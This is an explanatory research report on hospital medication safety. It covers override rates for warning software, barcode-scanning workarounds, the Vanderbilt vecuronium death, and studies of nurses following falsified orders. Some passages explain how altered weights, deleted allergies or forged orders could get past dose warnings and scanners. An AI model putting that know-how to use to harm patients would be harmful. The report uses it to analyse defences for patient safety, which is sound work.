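This is useful evidence that a hospital can drop mandatory checks without an obvious rise in harm. It is weaker evidence that the number of errors stayed the same, because errors were counted from staff reports, which leave out most of them. The hospital also kept double checks for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition, which were outside the pilot, and nurses could still ask a colleague whenever they had a question.

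Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy, suspects that technology had already taken over much of the second nurse's job in Michigan, because computers now calculate doses and scanners compare the drug with the order. But scanning can't catch a mistake in the order itself. In an example the consultancy gives, a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10, and the scan showed no error. The nurse began to doubt the dose only after giving it. She tested the patient's blood sugar, which was low, and gave glucose.

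### The dispute over mandatory double checks

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring routine double checks and let nurses decide when a second opinion is worthwhile. The checks take nurses away from watching patients and can delay urgent drugs, and she estimates that they cost Australian hospitals about A$5 million a day with no substantial safety benefit.

Patient Safety Solutions objects that the Sydney hospital required double checks for so many drugs that they were likely to become perfunctory. On this view, the study shows the effect of overusing double checks, and nurses might do them better if only a short list of dangerous drugs required them. The Michigan hospital's experience is some evidence against this, because it had already limited the requirement to higher-risk drugs and shortened the list without solving the problem.

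ISMP also wants fewer double checks, but would keep them where a mistake could do the most harm, such as with intravenous heparin, insulin, opioids and chemotherapy. It recommends barcode scanning to confirm the drug, dose and patient, and a second nurse to catch errors a scanner may miss, such as wrong pump settings or a line connected to the wrong pump. It cites studies in which independent checks found up to 95% of errors, which could cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. But the 95% comes from studies of pharmacy work, and Konwinski and colleagues complain that none of the research ISMP relied on took place on a nursing unit.

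According to ISMP, a nurse who calculates a dose afresh is unlikely to repeat a colleague's miscalculation. But a double check can fail when the mistake comes from something outside the nurses, such as a confusing label, which can mislead both of them even when they work separately. A manipulated order is an extreme example of such an outside source of error.

With ISMP's suggested checklist, the second nurse would look beyond the order and check whether the drug suits the diagnosis, whether the dose suits the patient's weight and test results, and whether those results belong to the patient. These checks could expose a forged order or a test result moved from another patient's record. But the nurses in White's study also had a prompt to consider whether the order made sense, and it didn't help. ISMP's checks are more specific, so they may work better, as the specific instruction about the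 wristband did.

Both sides would leave more second checks to the nurse's judgment, and British researchers plan to test a version of this. The protocol for *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) describes a feasibility study of removing unnecessary double checks in hospitals. The Sydney results suggest this is sensible for accidental errors, since the checks that nurses chose to do were the ones associated with fewer errors. But a nurse will usually ask for a second opinion only if something already seems wrong, and a manipulated order may look routine.

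## Why do clinicians override most medication warnings?

A software warning can flag a dangerous order that looks routine to the person reading it, but clinicians dismiss most of the warnings they see. In the two newest reviews to pool override rates, they overrode 80% and 90% of warnings about drug interactions. They are often right to, because many warnings concern orders that are safe for that patient. But by habitually overriding warnings, clinicians also let through the few orders that are dangerous.

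### Override rates since 2006

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 publications on overridden drug warnings, nine of which gave figures. Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of warning. The main exception was at a teaching hospital in Birmingham, where clinicians overrode only 27% of warnings about serious overdoses, compared with 53% for milder overdoses and 85% for the most serious interactions. An order for a tenfold heparin overdose would probably have triggered the kind of warning that clinicians there overrode least often.

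The rates have not obviously improved since then. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found an average override rate of 79.8% for interaction warnings, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found a rate of 90% for physicians. Almost all the variation between those studies came from real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

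Some clinicians see a great many warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software in two Saudi hospitals issued 323 warnings for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. Users overrode 95% of all warnings and gave no reason for more than a third.

There seems to be no comparable average for pharmacists, but warnings do change what they dispense. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* (2013) describes a study of eight dangerous drug pairs, which pharmacies dispensed together 21.3 times per 10,000 prescriptions before they had warnings and 14.7 times afterward. The warnings helped, but more than two-thirds of the pairs still reached patients.

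Nobody appears to have pooled override rates for nurses at the barcode scanner either. Nurses sometimes override dispensing cabinets out of habit when nothing is urgent, according to *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*.

The figures for infusion pumps are much better because the pumps record every warning. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), Souza, Mourad and colleagues, who work for the medical equipment company Baxter, analyzed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps issued about one warning for every three infusions that used the drug library, and users overrode 92.9% of the soft limits.

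Clinicians overrode even more (97.8%) of the warnings that appear when someone changes an infusion rate by more than a set percentage in one step. A pump with this feature should warn if a heparin infusion jumps from 10 milliliters an hour to 100. But nurses adjust infusion rates all the time, and these pumps issued about 20 rate-change warnings per 100 infusions.

Hard limits accounted for 68% of the warnings that led someone to reprogram the pump, but a small minority of all warnings. Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit warning as a "good catch", so the figure doesn't show how many of the original settings would have hurt anyone. A nurse can avoid a hard limit by running the pump without its drug library, as staff did for about 4% of infusions. In one hospital described in *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, departments outside intensive care bypassed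 the library 34% of the time, and staff found some of its limits too strict.

### Justified and unjustified overrides

An override can be the right decision. Van der Sijs and colleagues call it justified if the warning relies on wrong information about the patient, or if the drug's benefits outweigh its risks and staff can watch for side effects. It is unjustified if the prescriber ignores the warning, misunderstands it or clicks the wrong option. Following a poor warning and canceling a drug the patient needs is also an error.

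Researchers have to check the patient's chart to tell whether an override was appropriate. Nanji and colleagues did this for a sample of warnings in outpatient care. Prescribers saw 157,483 warnings on about two million orders and overrode 82,889 of the warnings, or 53%, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

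*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, including that one and a second by Nanji's team on hospital inpatients. The table compares both with a study of intensive care units in Boston. In each cell, the first figure is the share of warnings that prescribers overrode, and the second is the share of those overrides that reviewers considered appropriate.

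| Warning about | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded allergy | 77%, 92% | 82%, 97% | 84%, 83% |
| A drug interaction | 60%, 12% | 68%, 62% | 92%, 82% |
| A duplicate drug | 29%, 82% | 52%, 98% | Not studied |
| Kidney function | 78%, 12% | Not listed | 97%, 88% |
| The dose | Not studied | Not studied | 97%, 44% |

Prescribers were nearly always right to override allergy warnings, often because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. For interaction warnings, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 12% to 82%, and another intensive care study in the review found none appropriate. The range probably depends as much on the drugs and criteria each team chose as on the doctors. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similarly wide range, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate.

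The low figure for dose warnings matters most for the heparin example, but it comes from only 41 overrides, mostly of warnings about sedatives. In another intensive care study, 89% of dose overrides were judged appropriate.

Few researchers have checked what happened to patients after an override. The Boston team did, and recorded possible or definite drug injuries after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Only 4 of the 56 injuries were definite. The patients' illnesses could have caused the others, so the sixfold difference is better evidence that reviewers could recognize risky overrides than of how much harm the overrides did. In the older studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, 2.3% to 6% of overrides preceded an injury.

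### One real warning in 57

In a hypothetical hospital, 1 order in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software warns about 90% of dangerous orders and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are dangerous, and the software warns about 90 of them. It also warns about 4,995 of the 99,900 safe orders. Only 90 of the 5,085 warnings, or about 1 in 57, are for dangerous orders.

This is the base-rate problem. Safe orders are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms on even a small share of them far outnumber the real warnings. Catching more of the dangerous orders would hardly help, because even if the software caught all 100, about 1 warning in 51 would be real. If it caught the same number as now but warned about 0.5% of safe orders rather than 5%, about 1 in 7 would be real.

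A doctor at this hospital who sees ten warnings a day will get a real one about every six days. Dismissing them all unread will be the right decision more than 98% of the time. The doctor may never learn of the exceptions, because a dangerous order doesn't always injure the patient, and an injury can look like part of the illness. So each dismissal saves a little time and seems to do no harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become automatic in this way, until clinicians miss the warnings that could have prevented harm.

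Real warnings are more useful than the ones in this example, but not useful enough to keep people reading carefully. In AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2024), the share of clinically relevant warnings ranged from 8% to 83% across studies, with most results between 20% and 40%. A warning can be clinically relevant even if the order isn't dangerous, which probably explains part of the difference from the example. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, only 7.3% of 382 warnings were relevant, though the researchers had deliberately picked types that doctors often overrode.

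### Do repeated warnings wear people down?

Doctors seem to pay less attention to warnings they have seen before. Van der Sijs and colleagues describe a Boston hospital where the override rate for allergy warnings rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each warning when they received more warnings per visit.

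Clinicians are especially likely to override warnings about drugs the patient has taken before. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction warning were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 60% of these warnings if the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4% if not.

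Some overrides reflect good judgment, since a patient who has taken a drug safely for years is less likely to react badly to it. But overrides also help anyone who wants to tamper with an order, because a harmful change to a drug the patient already takes may trigger a warning that the doctor has dismissed many times.

Researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant warnings lead clinicians to dismiss even the important ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a way to measure alert fatigue. They argue that a high override rate isn't enough to show alert fatigue, because the overrides may be correct or clinicians may misjudge one particular type of warning. If clinicians were simply tired of warnings, they should override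 every type about equally often.

Doctors in the Boston intensive care units overrode 97% of dose warnings but only 2.3% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they had evidently not stopped reading altogether. Ray and colleagues suggest looking instead for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier level, which would require hospitals to judge responses repeatedly.

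### The trial that blocked the order

A hard stop keeps clinicians from easily dismissing a warning, but it can also block treatment that a patient needs. In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how they randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners to the new warning or to the hospital's usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber.

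The warning appeared when a prescriber ordered the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination greatly raises the risk of bleeding. Prescribers saw a message that the two drugs were "completely prohibited" together unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that they were ordering the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

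Prescribers dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 57% of the warnings, compared with 13.5% of the cases in the comparison group that would have triggered one. The ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to withhold the warning from the comparison group, because the warning seemed certain to work. After about six months, the board stopped the trial because four patients had missed or waited for treatment. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

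None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The researchers didn't count how many bleeds the warning prevented, so it's unclear whether it did more good than harm. Even with this strong a warning, prescribers reordered the drug within ten minutes in 43% of cases, and the warning's effect declined after the first three months.

A hard stop has fewer drawbacks if it requires a missing safety step rather than forbidding a drug. AHRQ describes one that required a hepatitis B test before chemotherapy, which can reactivate the virus. With the hard stop, doctors tested 99.3% of patients, compared with 40.2% without it, and fewer patients had severe flare-ups of liver disease.

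### Fewer warnings, sorted by danger

Most hospitals can't block every doubtful order, so they try to cut irrelevant warnings or rank the rest by risk. AHRQ reports a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The one that tailored warnings to each patient's record issued 93% fewer of them and was better at detecting real problems. Clinicians overrode only 37% of all the genetic warnings about painkillers, which also suggests that precise targeting helps.

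*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) shows how much the ranking can matter. A specialist hospital sorted its warnings into three levels:

| Level | Warnings | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The hospital didn't assign the levels at random, and the mandatory group presumably contained the clearest errors, so the ranking may not explain the whole difference. But the near-total failure of the reminders is hard to dismiss. The hospital put many warnings that a drug didn't fit the patient's diagnosis into this lowest level, and the study recommends keeping them there to avoid interrupting doctors.

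This makes sense for accidental errors, because these warnings often appear when a diagnosis is missing from the record, which is mostly harmless. It is less reassuring for manipulated orders, because a forger who ordered a normal dose of an unsuitable drug might trigger only a reminder, and prescribers at this hospital almost always ignored reminders. The system would be more likely to stop the tenfold heparin order if the hospital assigned extreme doses to the mandatory level, but the study recommends only the middle level for dose problems in general.

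### Warnings about manipulated orders

Warning software can catch a manipulated order only if its rules and the patient data it reads are correct. Suppose a drug has a limit of 15 milligrams per kilogram and a child weighs 20 kilograms, so the highest safe dose is 300 milligrams. If somebody changes the recorded weight to 60 kilograms, the software will accept 900 milligrams. It also won't warn about a drug to which the patient is dangerously allergic if somebody has deleted the allergy from the record, or about a drug that strains the kidneys if a false test result shows they are healthy.

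The lack of a warning may then reassure the people who check the order next. AHRQ lists overdependence on warnings among the unintended effects of these systems. Even without tampering, the lack of a warning is weak evidence that an order is safe, because the software in the studies AHRQ reviewed missed 9% to 62% of the problems it should have found.

Warning software also malfunctions by accident. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a suicide-risk warning that misfired because it used old entries on the patient's problem list instead of the reason for admission. Staff have a reason to complain about a warning that interrupts them needlessly, but they may not notice if someone disables a warning or raises its limit.

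When the software and data are intact, a forged order may well trigger a real warning, but the warning will look like all the others. If 1 order in a million at the hypothetical hospital is manipulated, and the software catches manipulated orders as reliably as other dangerous ones, about 1 warning in 56,500 will be about manipulation, which is too rare for any doctor to learn to recognize from experience.

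Clinicians may also override a warning because they blame the patient's record rather than the order. Poly and colleagues list missing weights, inaccurate allergy entries and out-of-date drug lists among the reasons for overrides. Clinicians who often see warnings based on bad data have good reason to suspect bad data again, even when the record is correct and the order has been manipulated.

The reason a clinician enters for an override doesn't help the next person much either. The most common one in the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed was "Will monitor", and a pharmacist can learn almost nothing from it about why the order is safe. An attacker using a doctor's login could choose the same reason, and it would look ordinary.

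Prescribers may also dismiss a warning because they expect someone else to catch a real problem. Van der Sijs and colleagues list trust in the pharmacy's check as one cause of overrides, even where the pharmacy doesn't perform that check. In the San Francisco antibiotic overdose, both the doctor and the pharmacist had dismissed warnings before the order reached the nurse. Nurses usually can't tell from the administration record whether anyone overrode warnings on an order.

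How well a hard stop protects against a forged order depends on its exceptions. In the Pennsylvania trial, prescribers could get past the stop by calling the pharmacy and explaining the order to someone who could question it, or by entering pneumonia as the reason, which the computer could not verify.

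## What does barcode scanning verify, and how do staff work around it?

Barcode scanning can detect that a nurse has picked up the wrong drug or is about to treat the wrong patient, but it can't detect that the order is wrong. In the best-known study, nurses on units with scanning made 41% fewer errors in giving drugs. But on many wards, staff skip the scan or do it in a way that no longer checks anything.

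### What the software compares

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes a routine in which the nurse compares each drug's label with the administration record before scanning it. If the drug doesn't match an order for that patient, the software beeps or shows a warning. The nurse can then fetch the right drug, or override the warning and enter a reason. The nurse can also override when a barcode won't scan.

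*Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, a study of a London hospital group, shows which warnings staff act on. It counts the mismatch warnings on four wards during September 2020.

| What did not match | Warnings | Staff changed what they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient's wristband | 114 | 82% |
| Wrong patient's order | 13 | 46% |
| Order had been stopped or had expired | 117 | 27% |
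| Everything else | 342 | 25% |
| All | 586 | 37% |

Staff took the wristband warnings seriously and overrode most of the others. Some of those other warnings were false alarms. For example, a nurse who gives two 2.5-milligram tablets for a 5-milligram dose may get a "wrong medication" warning. Frequent false alarms give people a reason to stop reading the warnings, as they do at order entry.

The warnings about stopped orders matter most for defending against manipulation. If a doctor discovers a forged order and cancels it, the warning should stop a nurse who has already collected the drug. Staff on the London wards carried on after 73% of these warnings. Some probably had good reason, such as an order that had lapsed by accident, but the log doesn't show how many.

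The software also checks the dose, again only against the order. In an example from Koppel and colleagues, a patient is due 4 milligrams of morphine and the hospital stocks 10-milligram syringes. Scanning the syringe triggers an overdose alarm, and the nurse has to override it or correct the recorded amount. If somebody had raised the order to 40 milligrams, the same syringe would count as a partial dose, and the nurse would have to explain giving too little.

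To find a bad order, the software needs dose rules that don't depend on the order. Koppel and colleagues mention advanced systems with daily and lifetime dose limits, though they didn't test any. A daily limit could stop a tenfold overdose at the bedside, even if the dose matched the order.

Scanning also relies on the barcodes being correct. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* identifies a risk that staff will assume a wristband is correct when it isn't, and give the patient somebody else's treatment. The drug check can be incomplete too. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, a pharmacist at a children's hospital complained that the system didn't warn staff when an ampoule had expired.

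### How many errors scanning prevents

*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010) studied an academic hospital as it introduced scanning together with an electronic administration record. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the new system.

| Type of error | Without scanning | With scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving drugs, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
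| Errors of this kind that could have caused harm | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying orders | 6.1% | 0% |

The hospital didn't assign units to the system at random, and it introduced two technologies at once. The copying errors disappeared because staff no longer copied orders by hand, which has little to do with the scanner. But the fall in potentially harmful errors is large, and that is hard to explain without the new system.

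Later results from Europe are more modest. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* followed six wards of a Dutch university hospital between 2018 and 2020. Observers found errors in 19.5% of doses before the change and 15.8% afterward. The hospital had also started packing each dose separately, and there was no comparison group, so scanning may account for only part of the drop. Van der Veen (2018), in *Information technology and medication safety*, cites a review in which three studies found fewer errors after hospitals introduced scanning and one found more, mostly wrong doses and wrong times.

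Nurses also seem to check identities more often when they have a scanner. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards in a British hospital. Nurses confirmed the patient's identity 74% of the time on the ward without scanning and more often on the ward with it, where drug rounds took no longer.

Koppel and colleagues give a rough idea of how often scanning prevents a mistake. Over a year, staff at four hospitals apparently changed the drug or patient after 23,828 mismatch warnings, or nearly 4 for every 1,000 scans. Some of those warnings must have been false alarms, but scanning would still prevent several mix-ups a day at a busy hospital.

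All these results concern departures from the order. Scanning probably has almost no benefit against a manipulated order unless someone has already canceled it.

### How staff get past the scanner

Koppel and colleagues studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on meetings and read a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround, which they sorted into skipped steps, steps in the wrong order and unauthorized steps.

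Nurses had stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorframes, clipboards and the scanner. Some wore the copies on a belt ring or up one sleeve like bangles. Others took tablets out of their packets and scanned the empty packaging, sometimes leaving unlabeled tablets on the cart as it moved from room to room.

In Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), a consultant recalls the first nurse he watched using a new scanning system. The drug's label was smudged, so the nurse copied a label from the order entry software and used that instead, which meant the software was comparing the order with itself.

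| What staff do | What the scan no longer shows |
|---|---|
| Scan a spare copy of the wristband | Whether the right patient is in the bed |
| Scan the drug after giving it | Any mistake in time to stop it |
| Scan drugs for several patients, then deliver them | Whether each patient gets their own drugs |
| Scan one packet several times | Whether the other packets hold the same drug and strength |
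| Scan a label copied from the order | Whether the vial contains what the doctor ordered |

In the override records, nurses gave 10.3% of 307,698 doses without a confirming scan of the drug and overrode the patient check in 4.2% of 142,203 cases. These rates understate the problem because the system records the scan of a spare wristband on a doorframe as a normal patient check.

Researchers have to watch nurses to see that kind of workaround. In four Dutch hospitals, observers accompanied 272 nurses as they gave 5,793 doses. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly why. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports at least one workaround in 63% of the doses. In 36% of those cases, the nurse hadn't followed the scanning procedure, for example by not scanning at all. In another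 28%, the problem was scanning the patient, who often had no wristband.

*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) found that the odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. This doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors, since a rushed nurse is likely to use more workarounds and make more errors. Missed doses made up 78% of the errors, and scanning does little to prevent them because a nurse who forgets a dose doesn't scan it.

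Across 613,868 doses on five London wards in 2019 and 2020, staff scanned between 5.6% and 67% of drugs and between 4.6% and 89% of patients, depending on the ward. The busiest ward, an acute medical unit, began by scanning about a quarter of its drugs and had almost stopped 16 months later. The pandemic made scanning harder, partly because staff couldn't easily take scanners into isolation rooms. All five wards were far below the 95% that the Leapfrog Group asks of US hospitals.

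### Too many patients and no working scanner

Nurses' workload had the strongest link to workarounds in the Dutch study. When nurses had six or more patients each, they used a workaround for 85% of doses, compared with 45% when they had five or fewer. They used one for 94% of doses on the evening round, compared with 54% in the early morning. These percentages are unadjusted, but both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Experience made no clear difference, so hospitals can't expect workarounds to decline as new nurses gain experience.

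Equipment problems explain much of the rest. Koppel and colleagues list 31 causes of workarounds, including dead batteries, lost wireless connections, carts too big for the patient's room, and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan.

Newer studies describe many of the same problems. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, staff had to print a new wristband when a patient arrived on the ward, and the printers often didn't work. Colleagues took the scanning laptops for other jobs, and spilled liquid medicine made labels illegible.

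Some staff also trust the scanner too much. Koppel and colleagues found nurses who no longer read the drug's name and dose before scanning because they expected an alarm if anything was wrong. This automation bias matters more for a manipulated order than a missing wristband does, because it removes the only part of the routine that might make a nurse doubt the dose. A nurse who skips the scan still has to look at the drug and the screen.

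Hospitals can raise scanning rates with fairly simple measures. One London ward went from scanning under 20% of its drugs to over 55% after a senior nurse started a friendly competition. Scan4Safety's *Research shows simple feedback dramatically improves NHS staff engagement with barcode scanning* describes a test in which weekly feedback raised the rate from 15% to 38%. Neither result shows whether nurses paid more attention to the orders themselves.

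### The death at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center died after a nurse injected vecuronium, a paralytic, instead of the sedative Versed. Federal inspectors made an unannounced visit in November 2018, and CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) contains their findings.

The patient had bleeding in the brain and was in the radiology department for a scan. According to *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error* in Becker's Hospital Review, the patient was claustrophobic and asked for something to ease the anxiety. The ordering and verification steps both worked as intended. A doctor ordered 2 milligrams of Versed, the order entered the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist verified it two minutes later.

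The nurse went to a dispensing cabinet and couldn't find the Versed. WBIR, a local television station, reported that the nurse then switched the cabinet to its override setting, typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list. Versed is a brand name for midazolam, so a cabinet that lists drugs by their generic names won't show it under "VE". At 2:59 p.m. the cabinet released vecuronium. Nobody had ordered that drug for this patient, so without the override the cabinet should not have released it. No pharmacist reviewed the override.

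According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the nurse then put the vial in a bag and wrote "PET scan, Versed 1-2 mg" on it, so anyone who checked the bag would have read the name of the right drug. In radiology, the nurse mixed the drug with liquid. This was a clue that it was the wrong drug, because vecuronium comes as a powder and midazolam is normally sold ready to inject. The nurse gave the injection and left without monitoring the patient. WBIR reported that staff then moved the patient into the scanner and didn't immediately notice that the patient had lost consciousness.

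Scanning the vial before the injection would have shown a mismatch, because the patient had no order for vecuronium. Hospitals have often introduced scanning on inpatient wards first and left out departments such as radiology. InpharmD's *What are best practices for medication barcode scanning?*, which summarizes ISMP's 2026 guidance, warns that limiting scanning to inpatient units leaves important gaps.

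CMS threatened to end the hospital's Medicare contract, then accepted its plan of correction on November 29, 2018, according to *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (Nashville Medical News, 2018).

At Vanderbilt, the drug didn't match a correct order, which is the kind of error that cabinets and scanners are good at stopping. If the order had named vecuronium, the cabinet would have released it without an override and the scan would have shown no mismatch. Catching the error would then have depended on the pharmacist questioning why a patient who was breathing unaided needed a paralyzing drug or, failing that, on the nurse knowing what the drug does.

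Cabinet overrides release urgent drugs and also let staff treat a patient when the record is wrong or the software is down. A hospital that blocked every override would depend even more on its computers.

### Do workarounds help staff refuse a bad order?

The usual view is that workarounds remove checks, but nurses who are used to going around the screen may be more willing to reject what it shows. If so, a hospital that enforced perfect scanning might stop more mix-ups but make its nurses more likely to follow a forged order.

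There is better evidence for the usual view, at least for accidental errors. The Dutch association is strong, and Vanderbilt shows how a bypassed check can kill someone. For manipulated orders, skipping the barcode scan itself costs little. Other workarounds that Koppel and colleagues found are more dangerous because they remove chances to notice a bad order:

- Nurses gave the next dose without checking whether the order had changed.
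- Nurses gave drugs without reading the conditions attached to the order.
- A second nurse confirmed a high-risk drug without looking at it.
- Doctors didn't review the administration record, sometimes because they had no login or training.

The doctor named on a forged order is the person most likely to recognize it as false, but only if they see it.

The case that workarounds can protect patients is weaker. Koppel and colleagues write that a workaround may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and that none of those they identified was malicious. Some nurses in London gave a different form of a drug from the one prescribed so that the patient wouldn't miss a dose. *"I know I shouldn't but …" the inevitable tension of using workarounds* reports that some nurses worked from a printed copy of the administration record. A nurse who printed the list before somebody altered an order would still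 see the original dose, but would also miss a genuine correction made after printing, so the printed list would protect the patient only by chance.

The reasons nurses enter for overrides also count against the idea. In the US records, the only reason nurses gave for more than three-quarters of drug overrides was that the barcode wouldn't scan. Those nurses were trying to give what the order called for, and the scanner was stopping them. Working around the scanner several times a shift gives a nurse practice at finishing the task, which is little preparation for refusing it.

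A nurse can refuse an order without a workaround, by holding the dose and phoning the doctor. None of these studies counted how often nurses did that because an order looked wrong. Research that compares each dose with the order could even record a justified refusal as a missed dose.

Helsinki University Hospital provides a little indirect evidence. Before it introduced a new record system with scanning, nurses could give a drug regardless of the original order. *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital* found that staff reported more ordering errors afterward, and suggests that this may be because the new routine depends on correct orders. When nurses can depart from an order, they may fix a bad one for their own patient and never report it. This explanation is uncertain because it rests on incident reports. But a silent fix would be risky if an order had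 been manipulated, because a nurse who gives the usual dose protects the patient for only one shift and leaves the false order in place for the next nurse.

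## What happened when orders or patient data were falsified on purpose?

In the 1960s, a researcher posing as a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered an overdose, and 21 of them set out to give it. Researchers have since shown nurses false blood pressure readings and staged a drug pump failure in front of a doctor who had not been warned. Prosecutors have also brought cases over real orders placed by people misusing doctors' accounts. The studies are small and the cases are few, but they are the closest available evidence on manipulated orders.

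### An overdose by telephone

Charles Hofling's team ran the experiment on night shifts at a psychiatric hospital, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. A man none of the nurses had met phoned and introduced himself as Dr. Smith from the psychiatry department. He asked for 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten for a patient, said he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Astroten was a sugar pill, but its label gave a maximum of 10 milligrams a day. It was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules banned telephone orders for drugs. A hidden observer stopped each nurse before the patient got anything.

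About half of the 21 nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others noticed but assumed a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Only one nurse questioned who Dr. Smith was.

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson tried a version closer to ordinary hospital work and got nearly the opposite result. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a sedative the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 prepared to give the drug. Because Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions at once, nobody can tell which one made the difference.

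An order on a screen has something in common with both experiments.

| | Hofling | Rank and Jacobson | Forged electronic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's name | Unknown to the nurse | Known | Usually known |
| Drug | Invented | Familiar | The attacker's choice |
| How the order arrives | By telephone, against the rules | By telephone | Through the normal system |
| Help from colleagues | Nobody at hand | Available | Depends on the ward |
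| Nurses who went along | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 | Unknown |

A nurse lacks the easiest reasons to refuse a forged electronic order. Hofling's nurses could have refused without knowing anything about Astroten, because the rules forbade telephone orders and the label gave the maximum dose. An electronic order comes through the approved system, perhaps with a pharmacist's verification, and may have no maximum dose displayed next to it. The nurse has to object to the dose itself, based on what they know about the drug.

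Rank and Jacobson's result suggests that a nurse's final check can work when the drug is familiar. They concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects, and can talk to each other normally, won't give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it. This is encouraging for heparin and insulin, which hospital nurses give all the time, but less so for drugs the ward rarely uses, which an attacker can choose instead.

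A nurse who sees a familiar name on an order has someone to phone, unlike the nurses in Hofling's study, but also has less reason to wonder who wrote the order.

A nurse reading an order on a screen can stop and ask a colleague, because no hurried doctor is waiting on the phone. But the nurse faces that pressure again when calling the doctor to question the dose. Hofling's nurses said that doctors became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused a telephone order. The doctor may also insist on the dose because of a falsified test result or an AI tool's draft.

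Even experienced teams often give way to a doctor who insists. In *Errors During Resuscitation* (2017), Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues had 48 teams treat a simulated infant with a dangerous heart rhythm. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician gave an incorrect order. Half the teams followed it, according to Simply Psychology. Teams were more likely to follow it when the actor behaved more hierarchically and team members challenged each other less.

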